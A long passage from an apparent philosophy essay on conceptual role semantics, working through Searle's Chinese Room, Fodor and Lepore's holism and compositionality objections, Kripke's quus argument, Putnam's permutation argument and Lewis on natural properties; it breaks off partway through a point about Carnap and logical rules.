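John Searle thought that symbols could have all the right effects and still mean nothing. His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of the stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say so, because it had stored general information about restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asks what it would be like to run such a program himself:

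1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with rules for which symbols to hand back in response.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. He doesn't know this.
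5. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about stories in English. He understands those stories but none of the Chinese ones, even though in the Chinese case he has everything a computer has when it runs the program. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this from a broader conclusion, that human minds are not computational systems. The example gives much weaker support to the broader conclusion, and Searle says he has not proved that people don't understand English by manipulating symbols.

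According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some critics respond that he would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if having a program with the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

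These answers are weaker than they look. Part of a person can do things that the person can't. His visual system, for example, works out distances by comparing the images from his two eyes, even if he knows no geometry. Searle's description of what the Chinese subsystem knows only describes what Searle himself knows. The stomach doesn't run the program, for the same reason that Block's bucket of water doesn't count.

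In another reply, which bears more directly on Harman's theory, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He also points out that anyone who replies this way gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. Harman would be happy to give that up, since he never thought that a purely inner role was enough.

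Block himself answers by distinguishing two things Searle might be doing with the rules. A modern physicist can work out what Aristotle, who did not distinguish average speed from speed at an instant, would have concluded. But she can't reason as he did, because she can't help seeing the distinction. Similarly, Searle may only be working out what a Chinese speaker would write. If so, the symbols don't have the roles they have in a Chinese speaker, and Block's theory does not imply that anything understands them. If they do have those roles, the theory implies that the system understands Chinese. Block thinks the story is persuasive because it is so hard to imagine the symbols having those roles.

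This won't convince anyone who shares Searle's reaction to both cases, but it explains why a role theorist can agree with him about Schank's program. The program's symbol for hamburgers was connected to some facts about restaurants, but not to the sight, smell or taste of a hamburger, or to hunger.

### Meaning that nobody has to read

The words in a cookbook mean something to a cook only if she reads them, which on Block's view involves translating them into symbols in her head. He calls this kind of meaning *inherited*. The symbols in her head have *autonomous* meaning, because she can use them without anyone reading them. Searle makes a similar distinction, and thinks a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who program and use it.

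Block holds that both kinds of meaning are conceptual roles, and that printed words inherit theirs from inner symbols. He can therefore say what would give the Chinese symbols autonomous meaning for the system in the room.

Searle argues instead that content comes from the causal powers of the brain. He compares this to photosynthesis, which depends on a particular chemistry, though perhaps another chemistry could do the same job. On his view, a machine could think if its causal powers were equivalent to the brain's. Block objects that this explains nothing, because if the powers are just whatever powers produce content, saying that a machine has them means only that it has states with content. Searle says it is an empirical question which machines have these powers, but Block suspects that only the machine itself could find out. And if a functional theory of content is true, any machine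 that is functionally like us will have equivalent powers.

Searle can show that someone else's theory is false without having one of his own, but without one he can't say why one pattern in a woman's brain is about water and another is about salt. Even if we knew that brains produce content as leaves produce sugar, we would still need to explain this difference.

### Experience as the source of content

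Searle's example depends on his knowing from his own experience that the Chinese symbols mean nothing to him. The physicist Roger Penrose concludes more generally that understanding, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires awareness. According to the phenomenal intentionality view, mental states get their content from conscious experience. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) lists its defenders, including Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Charles Siewert and, in his later work, Brian Loar.

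The view is most attractive for perception. When someone sees a red square, her experience seems to present a red square in front of her before she draws any conclusions from it. If she were hallucinating, no red square would be causing her experience, but it would still seem to her that one was there. Some defenders say the same about thinking. They hold that consciously thinking that snow is white is also an experience, and that Searle lacks this experience when he hands out a Chinese sentence about snow.

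One problem for theories that put consciousness first is that people have beliefs even when they are having no relevant experience. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that water is wet. A role theorist can say that she is still disposed to reason and act on this belief when she wakes. Another problem is that a blind person shares sighted people's concept of water without sharing their visual experiences of it. It is also hard to say what experience distinguishes a thought about democracy from a thought about oligarchy. Someone might picture the same parliament building during both thoughts, but she would draw different conclusions about who gets to vote.

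Angela Mendelovici, who defends a version of the view, answers that only some contents come directly from experience. Others depend on how a thinker would "cash out" her thoughts in terms of those basic contents. Chalmers remarks that this is in effect a conceptual role theory of the other contents.

Chalmers finds the same pattern in other recent work. He thinks that causal, teleological and experiential theories are promising for perception but hopeless for concepts like democracy. Theories based on inference do better with such concepts but leave too many interpretations open. Several philosophers have therefore proposed two-tier theories. Robbie Williams starts from Neander's teleological theory of perception, and Adam Pautz starts from conscious experience. Both then explain the content of thoughts by looking for the interpretation that makes best sense of the thinker.

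In Chalmers's own version, inference explains the second tier. He adapts Carnap's method for finding out what someone means by "horse". We show the person pictures or describe cases, ask whether each contains a horse, and take her dispositions to answer as fixing what the word applies to. We have to idealize these dispositions, because otherwise a cow she mistakes for a horse at night will count as a horse. The pictures and descriptions must also already have content, which is why he needs a first tier.

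On any such theory, a symbol's role in inference may explain most content, but it does not explain all of it. Harman could accept a first tier of causal relations to the world, since he would count them as part of a long-arm role. He could accept a first tier of experience only if experience is itself a matter of functional role.

### Beliefs without feeling

Block denies that function can fully explain experience. In 1978 he argued that functionalism would ascribe minds to things that may not have any, such as a large group of people organized to work like a single brain. By 1986 he thought that these arguments were strongest against functional theories of experience, and he was prepared to accept a functional theory of beliefs and other states with content. He divides pain into a functional state, which might make someone groan and reach for an aspirin, and a feeling, which we might be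 able to describe in terms of neurons but not in terms of its function.

Block recognizes that this may commit him to the possibility of creatures with all our beliefs but no experiences. Such a creature could believe it was in pain when it had only "ersatz" pain, a state with the usual causes and effects but no feeling. He admits that this possibility may make his position harder to defend, and cites Sydney Shoemaker's arguments against it.

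If the creature's belief has the same content that ours would have, it is false. But Block's two-factor theory suggests that the creature's word "pain" might instead refer to the ersatz state that normally causes it to use the word, just as "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth. Its belief would then have the same inner role as ours but a different truth condition, and it would be true. Either way, the creature has a belief without any feeling.

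In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding is possible without experience, because the structure of a meaning is separate from anyone's conscious access to it. Their example is the mathematical concept of a group, which they trace to Évariste Galois. Once mathematicians had defined groups, there were facts about them that nobody had yet thought of. They conclude that Searle failed to distinguish competence with meanings from awareness of them. They still agree with him that the original Chinese room understands nothing, because they think its rulebook is too crude to model how concepts are related.

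Searle could accept what they say about groups. Many consequences of a definition may go unnoticed, but this is also true of a definition in a closed book, and the book understands nothing. To show that something without experience could understand groups, they need to say what would make a system competent with the concept, and one way to do that is to describe the concept's role. If a system could use the concept to prove theorems, spot groups in unfamiliar problems and correct its own mistakes, Searle would have to say what about groups it still failed to understand.

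## Which inferences fix a meaning

People make many inferences with any one concept, and a theory that explains content by roles has to say which of them help fix that content. In an example from Block (1986), one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. We would naturally say that they share the concept of a tiger and disagree about what tigers are like. But suppose they differ over inferring "animal" instead, perhaps because one of them believes that tigers are machines. It is less obvious that this person has the same concept, and Block asks whether the two cases really differ in kind.

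The traditional answer is that a word's meaning is fixed by the inferences that hold by virtue of meaning alone. "Tigers are animals" is supposed to be analytic, or true by virtue of its meaning alone, while "Tigers are dangerous" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on what tigers are like. The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in 1951. Philosophers had explained "analytic" with terms like "synonymous", and he argued that those terms needed explaining just as much. He also held that observations test our beliefs in groups, so when a prediction fails we can give up any belief in the group, even one that looks like a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), philosophers have become more hopeful about the distinction in recent decades, but it remains controversial.

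### A dilemma about shared meanings

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, use Quine's attack against the theory. Together with a standard complaint about holism, it gives a dilemma with six premises. (An inference is analytic if it is valid by virtue of meaning alone.)

1. A word's meaning consists of some or all of the inferences that a person makes with it.
2. If all of them count, two people who differ over any of them mean different things by the word.
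3. Any two people differ over some of them.
4. People who mean different things by their words can't agree or disagree with each other.
5. If only some inferences count, they are the analytic ones.
6. There is no principled distinction between analytic inferences and the rest.

So if every inference counts, nobody ever disagrees with anybody, and if only some count, the theory can't say which.

The view that every inference helps fix a meaning is a form of holism. On this view, a difference in the meaning of one word spreads to the words linked to it. "Squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a woman who learns something about Australia slightly changes what she means by "squirrel". The view also implies that she can't change her mind about a claim. If she accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it, she now makes different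 inferences with the sentence, so what she rejects isn't what she used to accept.

Some philosophers argue that role theorists are committed to holism, because without a principled line between the inferences that fix a meaning and those that don't, all of them must fix it. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, replies that there is no principled line between bald men and other men either, and it doesn't follow that all men are bald. This is right, but there are clear cases of baldness, and a role theorist needs to find clear cases of inferences that fix the meaning of "tiger".

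### The rattling snake

Fodor and Lepore realize that a determined holist might accept all these odd consequences, so they add an argument from compositionality. Their example is a person who thinks that brown cows are dangerous. Block retells it with rattling snakes:

1. The meanings of "rattling" and "snake", and their arrangement, fix the meaning of "rattling snake".
2. The inferential roles of "rattling" and "snake" do not fix the inferential role of "rattling snake". Someone may infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake" but not from "rattling" or from "snake".
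3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

She also infers "animal" from "rattling snake", but this causes no trouble because she already infers "animal" from "snake". Fodor and Lepore think only analytic inferences carry over from words to phrases, which leads back to premise 5 of the dilemma.

They apply the same argument to Field's probabilities. Suppose someone believes that there are 1,000 snakes and 1,000 rattling things, that ten things are both, and that these ten are the only dangerous ones. For her, the probability that a snake is dangerous is 1 percent, and the same goes for a rattling thing, but for a rattling snake it is 100 percent. We couldn't work out the last number from the other two.

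Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, points out that Field's roles consist of conditional probabilities, not single numbers, so they already contain the information that seemed to be missing. For example, the role of "this rattling thing is dangerous" includes its probability given "this is a snake", which is 100 percent.

Block gives the same answer for inferences in general, and so rejects step 2 of the snake argument. If every inference counts, the role of "snake" includes the inference from "snake" to "dangerous if rattling". He defines the roles like this:

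role of a sentence = ⟨the inferences to it, the inferences from it⟩

role of a word = the set of these pairs for all the sentences that contain the word

For "This is a rattling snake", the first member of the pair might include an inference from "This is a snake and its tail is rattling", and the second would include the inference to "This is dangerous". The whole pair belongs to both the role of "snake" and that of "rattling", so the roles of the words do fix the role of the sentence.

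This reply works, but it makes compositionality very easy to achieve. Suppose a phrase book lists every possible sentence with its translation. If we define a word's meaning as the list of entries that contain it, the phrase book is compositional in Block's sense, but it doesn't explain how anyone understands a new sentence. Block accepts this and says that a theory of what meanings are need not also explain how people store and combine them.

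Paul Horwich, who defends a use theory of meaning, claims that compositionality puts no constraint on what words could mean. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, grant this if compositionality is only the claim that facts about words and syntax settle facts about sentences. But they care about compositionality because it helps explain why anyone who can think that John snores and that flounders swim can also think that flounders snore. They argue that this ability requires "snores" to contribute the same thing to every sentence it appears in.

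Block's roles meet that requirement, since a word brings the same enormous set of inferences to every sentence it occurs in. But nobody could have the complete role of "snores" without already having the role of "flounders snore". A holist could say that a brain stores a fairly small stock of beliefs and habits that together produce all the inferences. This is plausible, but then the stock explains how people understand new sentences, and we want to know which items in it belong to the meaning of "snake" and which are just beliefs about snakes.

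### Must an inference that fixes meaning be analytic?

Fodor and Lepore have another objection to Block's reply. If the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" is part of the meaning of "snake", they say, then "rattling snakes are dangerous" is analytic, which they call preposterous. They assume that any inference that helps constitute a word's meaning is analytic, an assumption Block calls the "Plausible-Sounding Principle". Premise 5 of the dilemma also depends on this principle.

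Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, argues that an inference can help fix a word's meaning without being valid. Suppose the inference from "dog" to "animal" is part of what gives "dog" its meaning. Then a person must be prepared to make the inference if she is to mean dog by "dog", but she could be prepared to make it even if it were a bad one. The view that the word's meaning guarantees the inference is valid seems plausible because people confuse being valid with being *regarded* as valid. Boghossian admits that he made this mistake himself in an earlier draft.

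A chemist in 1750, for example, may have had to infer "contains phlogiston" from "burns" in order to mean what other chemists meant by "phlogiston". The inference was bad, so it wasn't analytic. Role theorists can therefore reject premise 5.

Boghossian also attacks premise 6, which Fodor and Lepore explain as the claim that no inferences are valid by virtue of meaning alone. "Gorse" and "furze" are two names for the same shrub. If they have the same meaning, the inference from "this is gorse" to "this is furze" is valid by virtue of meaning. Fodor and Lepore think there are facts about what words mean, so they should accept that two words could have the same meaning. They might instead deny that anyone can know an analytic truth without evidence from experience, but role theorists don't have to claim that anyone can. In their reply to Boghossian, Fodor and Lepore said that Quine had ruled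 out inferences whose *acceptance* makes a person's words mean what they do. Boghossian answers that this assumes conceptual role semantics is false.

Block rejects the Plausible-Sounding Principle for a different reason. He applies holism only to narrow content, which isn't true or false until we add the thinker's surroundings, and so can't be true by virtue of meaning. In one of his examples, people on another planet use "water" for H2O, but most of what they call "liquid" consists of slippery grains of solid material. Their sentence "water is a liquid" could have the same inner role as ours and yet be false. Boghossian thinks Block avoids analyticity only by choosing a notion of meaning that leaves out truth, and that the issue returns if we ask which sentences people may assert because of their meanings alone. Block replies that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. Boghossian's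 distinction between being valid and being regarded as valid is more useful to role theorists, because it doesn't depend on narrow content.

Analytic inferences would be a poor choice for premise 5 in any case, because there are too few of them to distinguish one meaning from another. Perhaps "cats are grown-up kittens" is analytic, but then so is "dogs are grown-up puppies". If we ignore the particular words, "cat" and "dog" have the same pattern of analytic inferences. We could add that cats are feline and dogs are canine, but a role theorist would then have to explain how "feline" differs in meaning from "canine".

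### Inferences that explain the others

If the inferences that fix a meaning aren't picked out by being analytic, something else has to pick them out. Boghossian thinks only a non-holistic version of the theory is plausible, but he admits that nobody has come close to saying which inferences it should include.

Peacocke suggested that the inferences that fix a meaning are the ones a thinker finds primitively compelling. This works well for "and" but badly for "tiger". A man who was once mauled by a tiger may go straight from "tiger" to "dangerous" without further argument, while a zoologist may accept that tigers are animals because of what she knows about their cells. Tyler Burge and Timothy Williamson doubt that any inference is strictly required for a meaning, since someone can understand a word and still question even a standard inference with it. For example, a logician who rejects a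 usual rule for "if" doesn't seem to be using a different word.

Horwich instead picks out the basic regularities in a word's use, meaning those that explain all the others. We can look for these without knowing what the word means, so his proposal avoids the circularity of choosing inferences that are "valid because of their meaning". Suppose a child learns to apply "tiger" to striped animals at the zoo and to anything of the same kind. Later she reads that tigers kill people, and begins to infer "dangerous". This inference isn't basic, because her original habit and what she read explain it. But her inference to "animal" might have a similar explanation, since she could have worked out that the creatures at the zoo were animals by watching them eat and breathe. Neither inference in Block's example would then be basic for her, so the two might not differ in kind.

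Horwich's proposal has trouble with people who learned the same word in different ways. A villager whose parents warned him about "tigers" before he had seen one may have started with the inference from "tiger" to "dangerous". If his basic regularity differs from the girl's, they mean different things by "tiger", even if as adults they say all the same things about tigers. Horwich could reply that meaning depends on the regularity that explains their use now, not on how they learned the word. But then we need a way to tell which of an adult's many habits with a word explains the rest.

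David Lewis's proposal is less strict. If three inferences, A, B and C, are closely connected with "if", we can say that a word means "if" when it has most of them:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Someone who rejects C can then mean the same as someone who rejects A, so premise 2 is false. This allows for the occasional logician who rejects one of the inferences. But it also makes it more likely that two different concepts will fit the definition, and we still have to decide which inferences go on the list.

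Premise 2 also fails if meaning depends on all of a person's inferences but isn't identical to them. The result of an election depends on every vote, but one voter can usually change her vote without changing the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* attribute views of this kind to Ted Warfield, Peter Pagin and Henry Jackman.

On such a view, a role can fix a content even though most small changes in the role don't affect the content. But the comparison with elections works because elections have a rule for counting votes, and a role theorist would need a rule for determining meanings from inferences. Peacocke's rule is one candidate, and it requires a list of basic inferences.

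### Disagreement without a shared role

Block's two-factor theory lets him reject premise 4. If one person says that toads cause warts and another denies it, their words have different inner roles but refer to the same animals and growths. They disagree because their claims cannot both be true.

This led Block to take back part of his argument that one-factor and two-factor theories are equivalent. A two-factor theorist can be a holist about inner roles without being one about reference, but a one-factor theorist who is a holist will most naturally count every part of a long-arm role toward meaning, so no two people share a meaning in any sense. Harman could avoid this by comparing only the outer parts of two people's roles when judging whether they disagree.

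Reference doesn't help as much with psychology, because Block needs inner roles to explain why different people behave alike. Fodor and Lepore object that if no two people share a belief, there can't be a law that believing oneself in danger releases adrenalin. Block answers that a law need not mention any particular belief. For example, it might be a law that, for any goal and any action, someone who wants the goal and believes the action is necessary for it will try to take that action. This can be true of everyone even if no two people have exactly the same goal. But laws this general don't explain what two frightened pedestrians have in common that a hungry one lacks.

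### Scoring the overlap

Harman and Block suggest that similarity in meaning between people is a matter of degree. Block compares this to replacing belief and disbelief with degrees of confidence, which avoids some paradoxes. He proposes a "multidimensional gradient" of similarity, but concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions are.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that three people make these inferences from "tiger":

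| Inference | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| is an animal | yes | yes | no |
| has stripes | yes | yes | yes |
| has claws | yes | yes | yes |
| is dangerous | yes | no | yes |
| lives in Asia | yes | no | yes |
| makes a good pet | no | yes | no |

A simple score for two people is the number of inferences they both make, divided by the number that at least one of them makes. Ana and Ben share three out of six, which gives 0.50. Ana and Cal share four out of five, which gives 0.80. So Ana's meaning is closer to that of Cal, who thinks tigers are machines. Other choices give other results:

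| Inferences counted | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| all six, equally | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| all six, with "animal" counting ten times | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| only "animal", "stripes" and "claws" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| only "dangerous" and "good pet" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| all six, plus 94 that everyone makes, such as "is not a building" | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Giving "animal" extra weight reverses the order of similarity, and adding trivial inferences makes everyone's meanings nearly the same. Saying that "animal" deserves the extra weight because it is part of the meaning brings back the analytic–synthetic distinction as a matter of degree.

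Block could reply that we should choose inferences to suit our purpose, since no single score is the right one. To predict who will run from a tiger, we should look at "dangerous", where Ana and Cal are alike. Akeel Bilgrami has a similar view about conversation. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that you both think sugar is sweet, but not what either of you thinks about where it comes from. This approach is sensible, but it works least well in a disagreement, where the inference that matters most is the one the two people don't share.

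### What counts as the same inference

Fodor and Lepore's main objection to similarity is that it presupposes the shared contents it was meant to replace. The table counts Ana and Ben as making the same inference when both go from "tiger" to "animal". But if holism is true, they don't mean the same thing by "animal", because they differ about tigers, which they both call animals. Strictly speaking, no two people would have a "yes" in the same row, so every score would be zero.

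They also argue that if meanings are only similar, compositionality must be a matter of degree too, so someone who knows the words of a new sentence would only "sort of" understand it. This is less worrying. If we roughly know the length and width of a room, we can roughly work out its area, even though the rule for multiplying them is exact. Likewise, someone who roughly understands "quark" roughly understands "quarks are tiny".

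One answer to the main objection is to use reference to decide which inferences count as the same. Ana's and Ben's words "animal" are true of the same things, so their inferences to "animal" count as the same, whatever else they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a way for two-factor theorists to make sense of similarity. It works for neighbours like Ana and Ben, but not for Putnam's Oscars. Their words "water" differ in reference, so none of their inferences from "water" would count as the same, even though their thoughts have the same narrow content.

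Another answer is to compare whole patterns of links without labelling the rows first. We could pair Ana's symbols with Ben's in whatever way preserves the most links, including links to what Ana and Ben see and do. Paul Churchland answered Fodor and Lepore along these lines in 1998, and researchers compare the inner states of AI models in a similar way. The Oscars would then match perfectly, as they should. But the method works only if one pairing is better than all the others. In the counting machine that beeped at every "1", S1 and S2 had the same links, so if we compared two such machines, either way of pairing their states would fit equally well.

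## Whether a role can fix one content rather than another

The counting machine that beeps at every "1" has only two states, so it is no surprise that we can label them either way. A person's concepts have far more links to each other and to the world, but Kripke, Putnam and Carnap each gave an argument that casts doubt on whether only one interpretation fits them all. Kripke's argument is about a word for a mathematical function, Putnam's is about names and predicates, and Carnap's is about logical words.

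Such arguments could have three different conclusions, which are easy to run together. Suppose we ask what a woman means by "plus":

- There may be *no fact* about what she means. Nothing makes it true that she means one thing by the word and not another.
- There may be *several equally good interpretations*. The facts rule out multiplication and most other candidates, but they leave more than one.
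- There may be a *hidden fact*. She means one particular thing, but nobody can find out what it is.

Harman's traveller to Twin Earth can be interpreted in several equally good ways. Partway through her stay, we can take her word "water" to be about H2O or about XYZ, but not about sand. If a hidden fact settled which of the two she meant, her content would still be determinate.

### Plus and quus

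Kripke presented his argument in a 1982 book as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Suppose that the woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says "125". A sceptic tells her that she should have said "5", because in the past she used "+" for a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

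Every sum she has done fits this function. She once answered "22" when asked for 12 + 10, and 12 quus 10 is also 22. But 68 quus 57 is 5 rather than 125.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he asks whether "125" is the right answer to the question as the speaker understands it, which depends on the function she uses "+" for. He grants that she calculates accurately and remembers her past perfectly, and he lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. He is therefore asking what could make it true that she meant addition, rather than how she knows that she did.

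She might say that she learned to add by counting. To add 68 and 57, she makes a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic replies that perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule she cites will contain words that he can reinterpret in the same way.

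A role theorist will point out that a functional role includes possible effects as well as actual ones. Even before anyone asked the speaker for 68 + 57, she was disposed to answer "125". This does show that she didn't mean quus, but the sceptic can choose another function. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to add them. Suppose that "skaddition" gives the sum of any numbers she is disposed to add, and 5 for all others. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

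A speaker's dispositions also include tendencies to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the 1, she will answer "115" when asked for 68 + 57. If she means whatever function her answers follow, then she means a function whose value for 68 and 57 is 115, so she has not made a mistake.

### Idealized dispositions

The usual reply appeals to what she would say in ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke objects that there are two ways to describe these conditions, and neither works. We could describe them physically, by supposing that she lives for a billion years and has a great deal of extra brain matter. But nobody knows what such a creature would say; she might go mad or start giving quus-like answers. Or we could suppose that she can carry out her intentions for numbers of any size. Then she will give the sum if she intends to add, but the sceptic asked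 what makes it true that she intends to add.

Fodor answered that science idealizes like this all the time. The ideal gas law describes gases whose molecules take up no space, and physicists use it without knowing what else would happen if such molecules existed. This shows that we needn't know everything about an ideal adder. But physicists can say which features of a real gas they are ignoring. A role theorist has to say which features of the woman's brain are limitations, and which belong to her way of using "+", without assuming that she is adding.

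A better reply is based on how she gets her answers. She adds the digits in the right-hand column, carries if necessary, and repeats this for each column to the left. A machine that computed skaddition would presumably need an extra part to detect very long numbers and produce "5". If her brain has no such part, she stops only because she runs out of time. This seems a good reason to prefer addition, and it appeals only to causes and effects. Kripke would say that a physical mechanism can also break down, and that nothing in the mechanism itself distinguishes a breakdown from normal working, so the reply handles very long numbers better than forgotten carries.

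Kripke thought that most objections to explaining meaning by dispositions came down to the fact that if the woman means addition, she *ought* to answer "125", whereas her dispositions settle only what she would answer. One could instead say that meaning addition is a basic fact about her that nothing else explains. Kripke allowed that this may be irrefutable but called it desperate, since it leaves unexplained how a state of a finite mind could settle the right answer in endlessly many cases. It would also mean giving up conceptual role semantics.

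If Kripke's whole argument succeeds, there is no fact about what she means. The point about long numbers, on its own, supports only the weaker conclusion that several interpretations are equally good, since addition and skaddition both fit her answers but multiplication doesn't. In neither case is the fact merely hidden from her, because the sceptic has already allowed her to know everything about herself.

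### Three cities and a permutation

In a 1981 book, Putnam argued that an interpretation on which a person's words have their usual references can be turned into one that gives them different references but makes exactly the same sentences true. His argument doesn't depend on there being cases that the person's dispositions don't cover.

Suppose the world contains only three things, the cities of Oslo, Rome and Cairo. A simple language has two names, "Oslo" and "Cairo", and one relation word, "is north of". It has no name for Rome. The relation word is true of three pairs: Oslo and Rome, Oslo and Cairo, and Rome and Cairo.

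Now permute the cities, which means matching each with one of the three so that none gets used twice. Match Oslo with Rome, Rome with Cairo, and Cairo with Oslo. Then reinterpret every word by replacing each city with its match:

| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Rome |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Oslo |
| "is north of" | (Oslo, Rome), (Oslo, Cairo), (Rome, Cairo) | (Rome, Cairo), (Rome, Oslo), (Cairo, Oslo) |

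The language has four simple sentences, and all of them keep their truth values:

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is north of Cairo | true: (Oslo, Cairo) is listed | true: (Rome, Oslo) is listed |
| Cairo is north of Oslo | false: (Cairo, Oslo) is not listed | false: (Oslo, Rome) is not listed |
| Oslo is north of Oslo | false: (Oslo, Oslo) is not listed | false: (Rome, Rome) is not listed |
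| Cairo is north of Cairo | false: (Cairo, Cairo) is not listed | false: (Oslo, Oslo) is not listed |

Longer sentences keep their truth values too. "Oslo is north of something that is north of Cairo" is true on the usual interpretation because of Rome. On the permuted one it is true because of Cairo, since (Rome, Cairo) and (Cairo, Oslo) are both on the new list. In general, a pair is on the old list exactly when the pair of its matches is on the new one, so every sentence has the same truth value on both interpretations.

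We can also reinterpret the words so that each sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Let the reinterpreted "is north of" hold between two cities when the city matched with the first is north of the city matched with the second. "Oslo is north of Cairo" then says that this new relation holds between Rome and Oslo. The relation holds between them exactly when Oslo is north of Cairo, even if we imagine moving the cities around. The sentence keeps its truth condition, though every word in it has changed its reference.

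This defeats several earlier proposals about how roles fix reference. Peacocke's rule, which selects the interpretation that makes a thinker's basic inferences correct, doesn't favour either interpretation, because an inference that never leads from truth to falsehood on one never does so on the other. Ramsey's idea that beliefs are true when they lead to useful behaviour doesn't separate them either, because whole beliefs have the same truth conditions on both.

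If Putnam's argument succeeds, words have several equally good interpretations, but the truth conditions of whole sentences may still be determinate. A philosopher who cares only about truth conditions might accept this. Block can't easily accept it, since his outer component includes what a word refers to. It is also hard to believe that "Oslo" is no more about Oslo than about Rome.

### Whether "cause" can mean something else

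Harman and Block can both reply that people use the word "Oslo" as they do because of events in Oslo, not events in Rome.

Putnam answered that we can reinterpret the word "cause" too. Suppose we add the sentence "Oslo causes people to use the word 'Oslo'". On the permuted interpretation, "Oslo" refers to Rome, but the sentence is still true if we also reinterpret "causes" so that it is true of Rome and the use of that word. Putnam concluded that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory", which we can reinterpret along with the rest.

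David Lewis, among others, thought this reply missed the point. Causal theorists hold that causation connects the word with the city, whatever our sentence about causation means. Bread would still nourish people if they changed the meaning of "nourish". Similarly, radar waves bounce off planes and reach Harman's radar aimer whether or not anyone has a word for this.

Lewis seems right about this, but the causal theorist still has to explain why causation is the relation that matters for reference, rather than the permuted relation that connects "Oslo" with Rome. One answer is that causation explains what speakers do. If Oslo gets a new opera house, people start using the word "Oslo" in new sentences, and nothing similar happens when Rome gets one. But anyone who gives this answer also faces the causal theory's other problems, such as the disjunction problem and the fact that numbers don't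 cause anything.

### Natural properties

Lewis proposed in the 1980s that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. Things that share a *natural* property, such as a certain electric charge, really resemble each other, whereas things that share an unnatural one may have nothing else in common. He held that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough.

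This would answer both Putnam and Kripke. Defining the permuted "is north of" takes an arbitrary matching of cities as well as the relation of being north, and defining quus takes a special exception for numbers of 57 or more. The proposal would favor the usual interpretations because they need no such additions. Kripke had rejected a proposal that sounds similar, on which the woman means addition because this is the simplest hypothesis. He objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is already a fact for them to be about. Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because he thinks naturalness helps to make it a fact that she means addition.

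It isn't clear how to measure naturalness, however. Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue", which in one version applies to green things until 2100 and to blue things afterwards. "Bleen" applies to blue things until 2100 and to green things afterwards. "Grue" looks unnatural because its definition mentions a date. But someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which applies to grue things until 2100 and to bleen things afterwards. So we can't show that green is more natural by comparing definitions unless we know which words to start from. Lewis thought the difference in naturalness was an objective feature of the world.

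Naturalness also must not count for too much. "Jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we always preferred the most natural candidate, the word would presumably refer to only one of them, and the other would not be jade, even though jewellers call both "jade". Lewis therefore has to balance naturalness against use, and he offers no formula for doing so.

The main problem with Lewis's proposal, for a role theorist, is that it makes content depend on something besides a role. It can also make facts about meaning hard to find. Suppose that two properties fit people's use of a word equally well, and that one of them is more natural for reasons physicists will never discover. The word then refers to the more natural property, but nobody will ever know that it does.

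### Carnap and the theorems

Logical words looked like the best case for conceptual role semantics. In 1937 Carnap wrote that any choice of rules would determine the meanings of the basic logical symbols. *Carnap on Quantum Mechanics* (2023) recounts that by 1943 he had found that the rules of classical logic don't determine those meanings.

A *valuation* makes every sentence either true or false. It respects an inference if it doesn't make the premises true and the conclusion false. A *theorem* is a sentence that we can prove without any premises, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Now take the valuation that makes all theorems true and every other sentence false:

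1. It respects every classical inference. If it makes the premises true, they are theorems. Whatever follows from theorems is also a theorem, so it makes the conclusion true.
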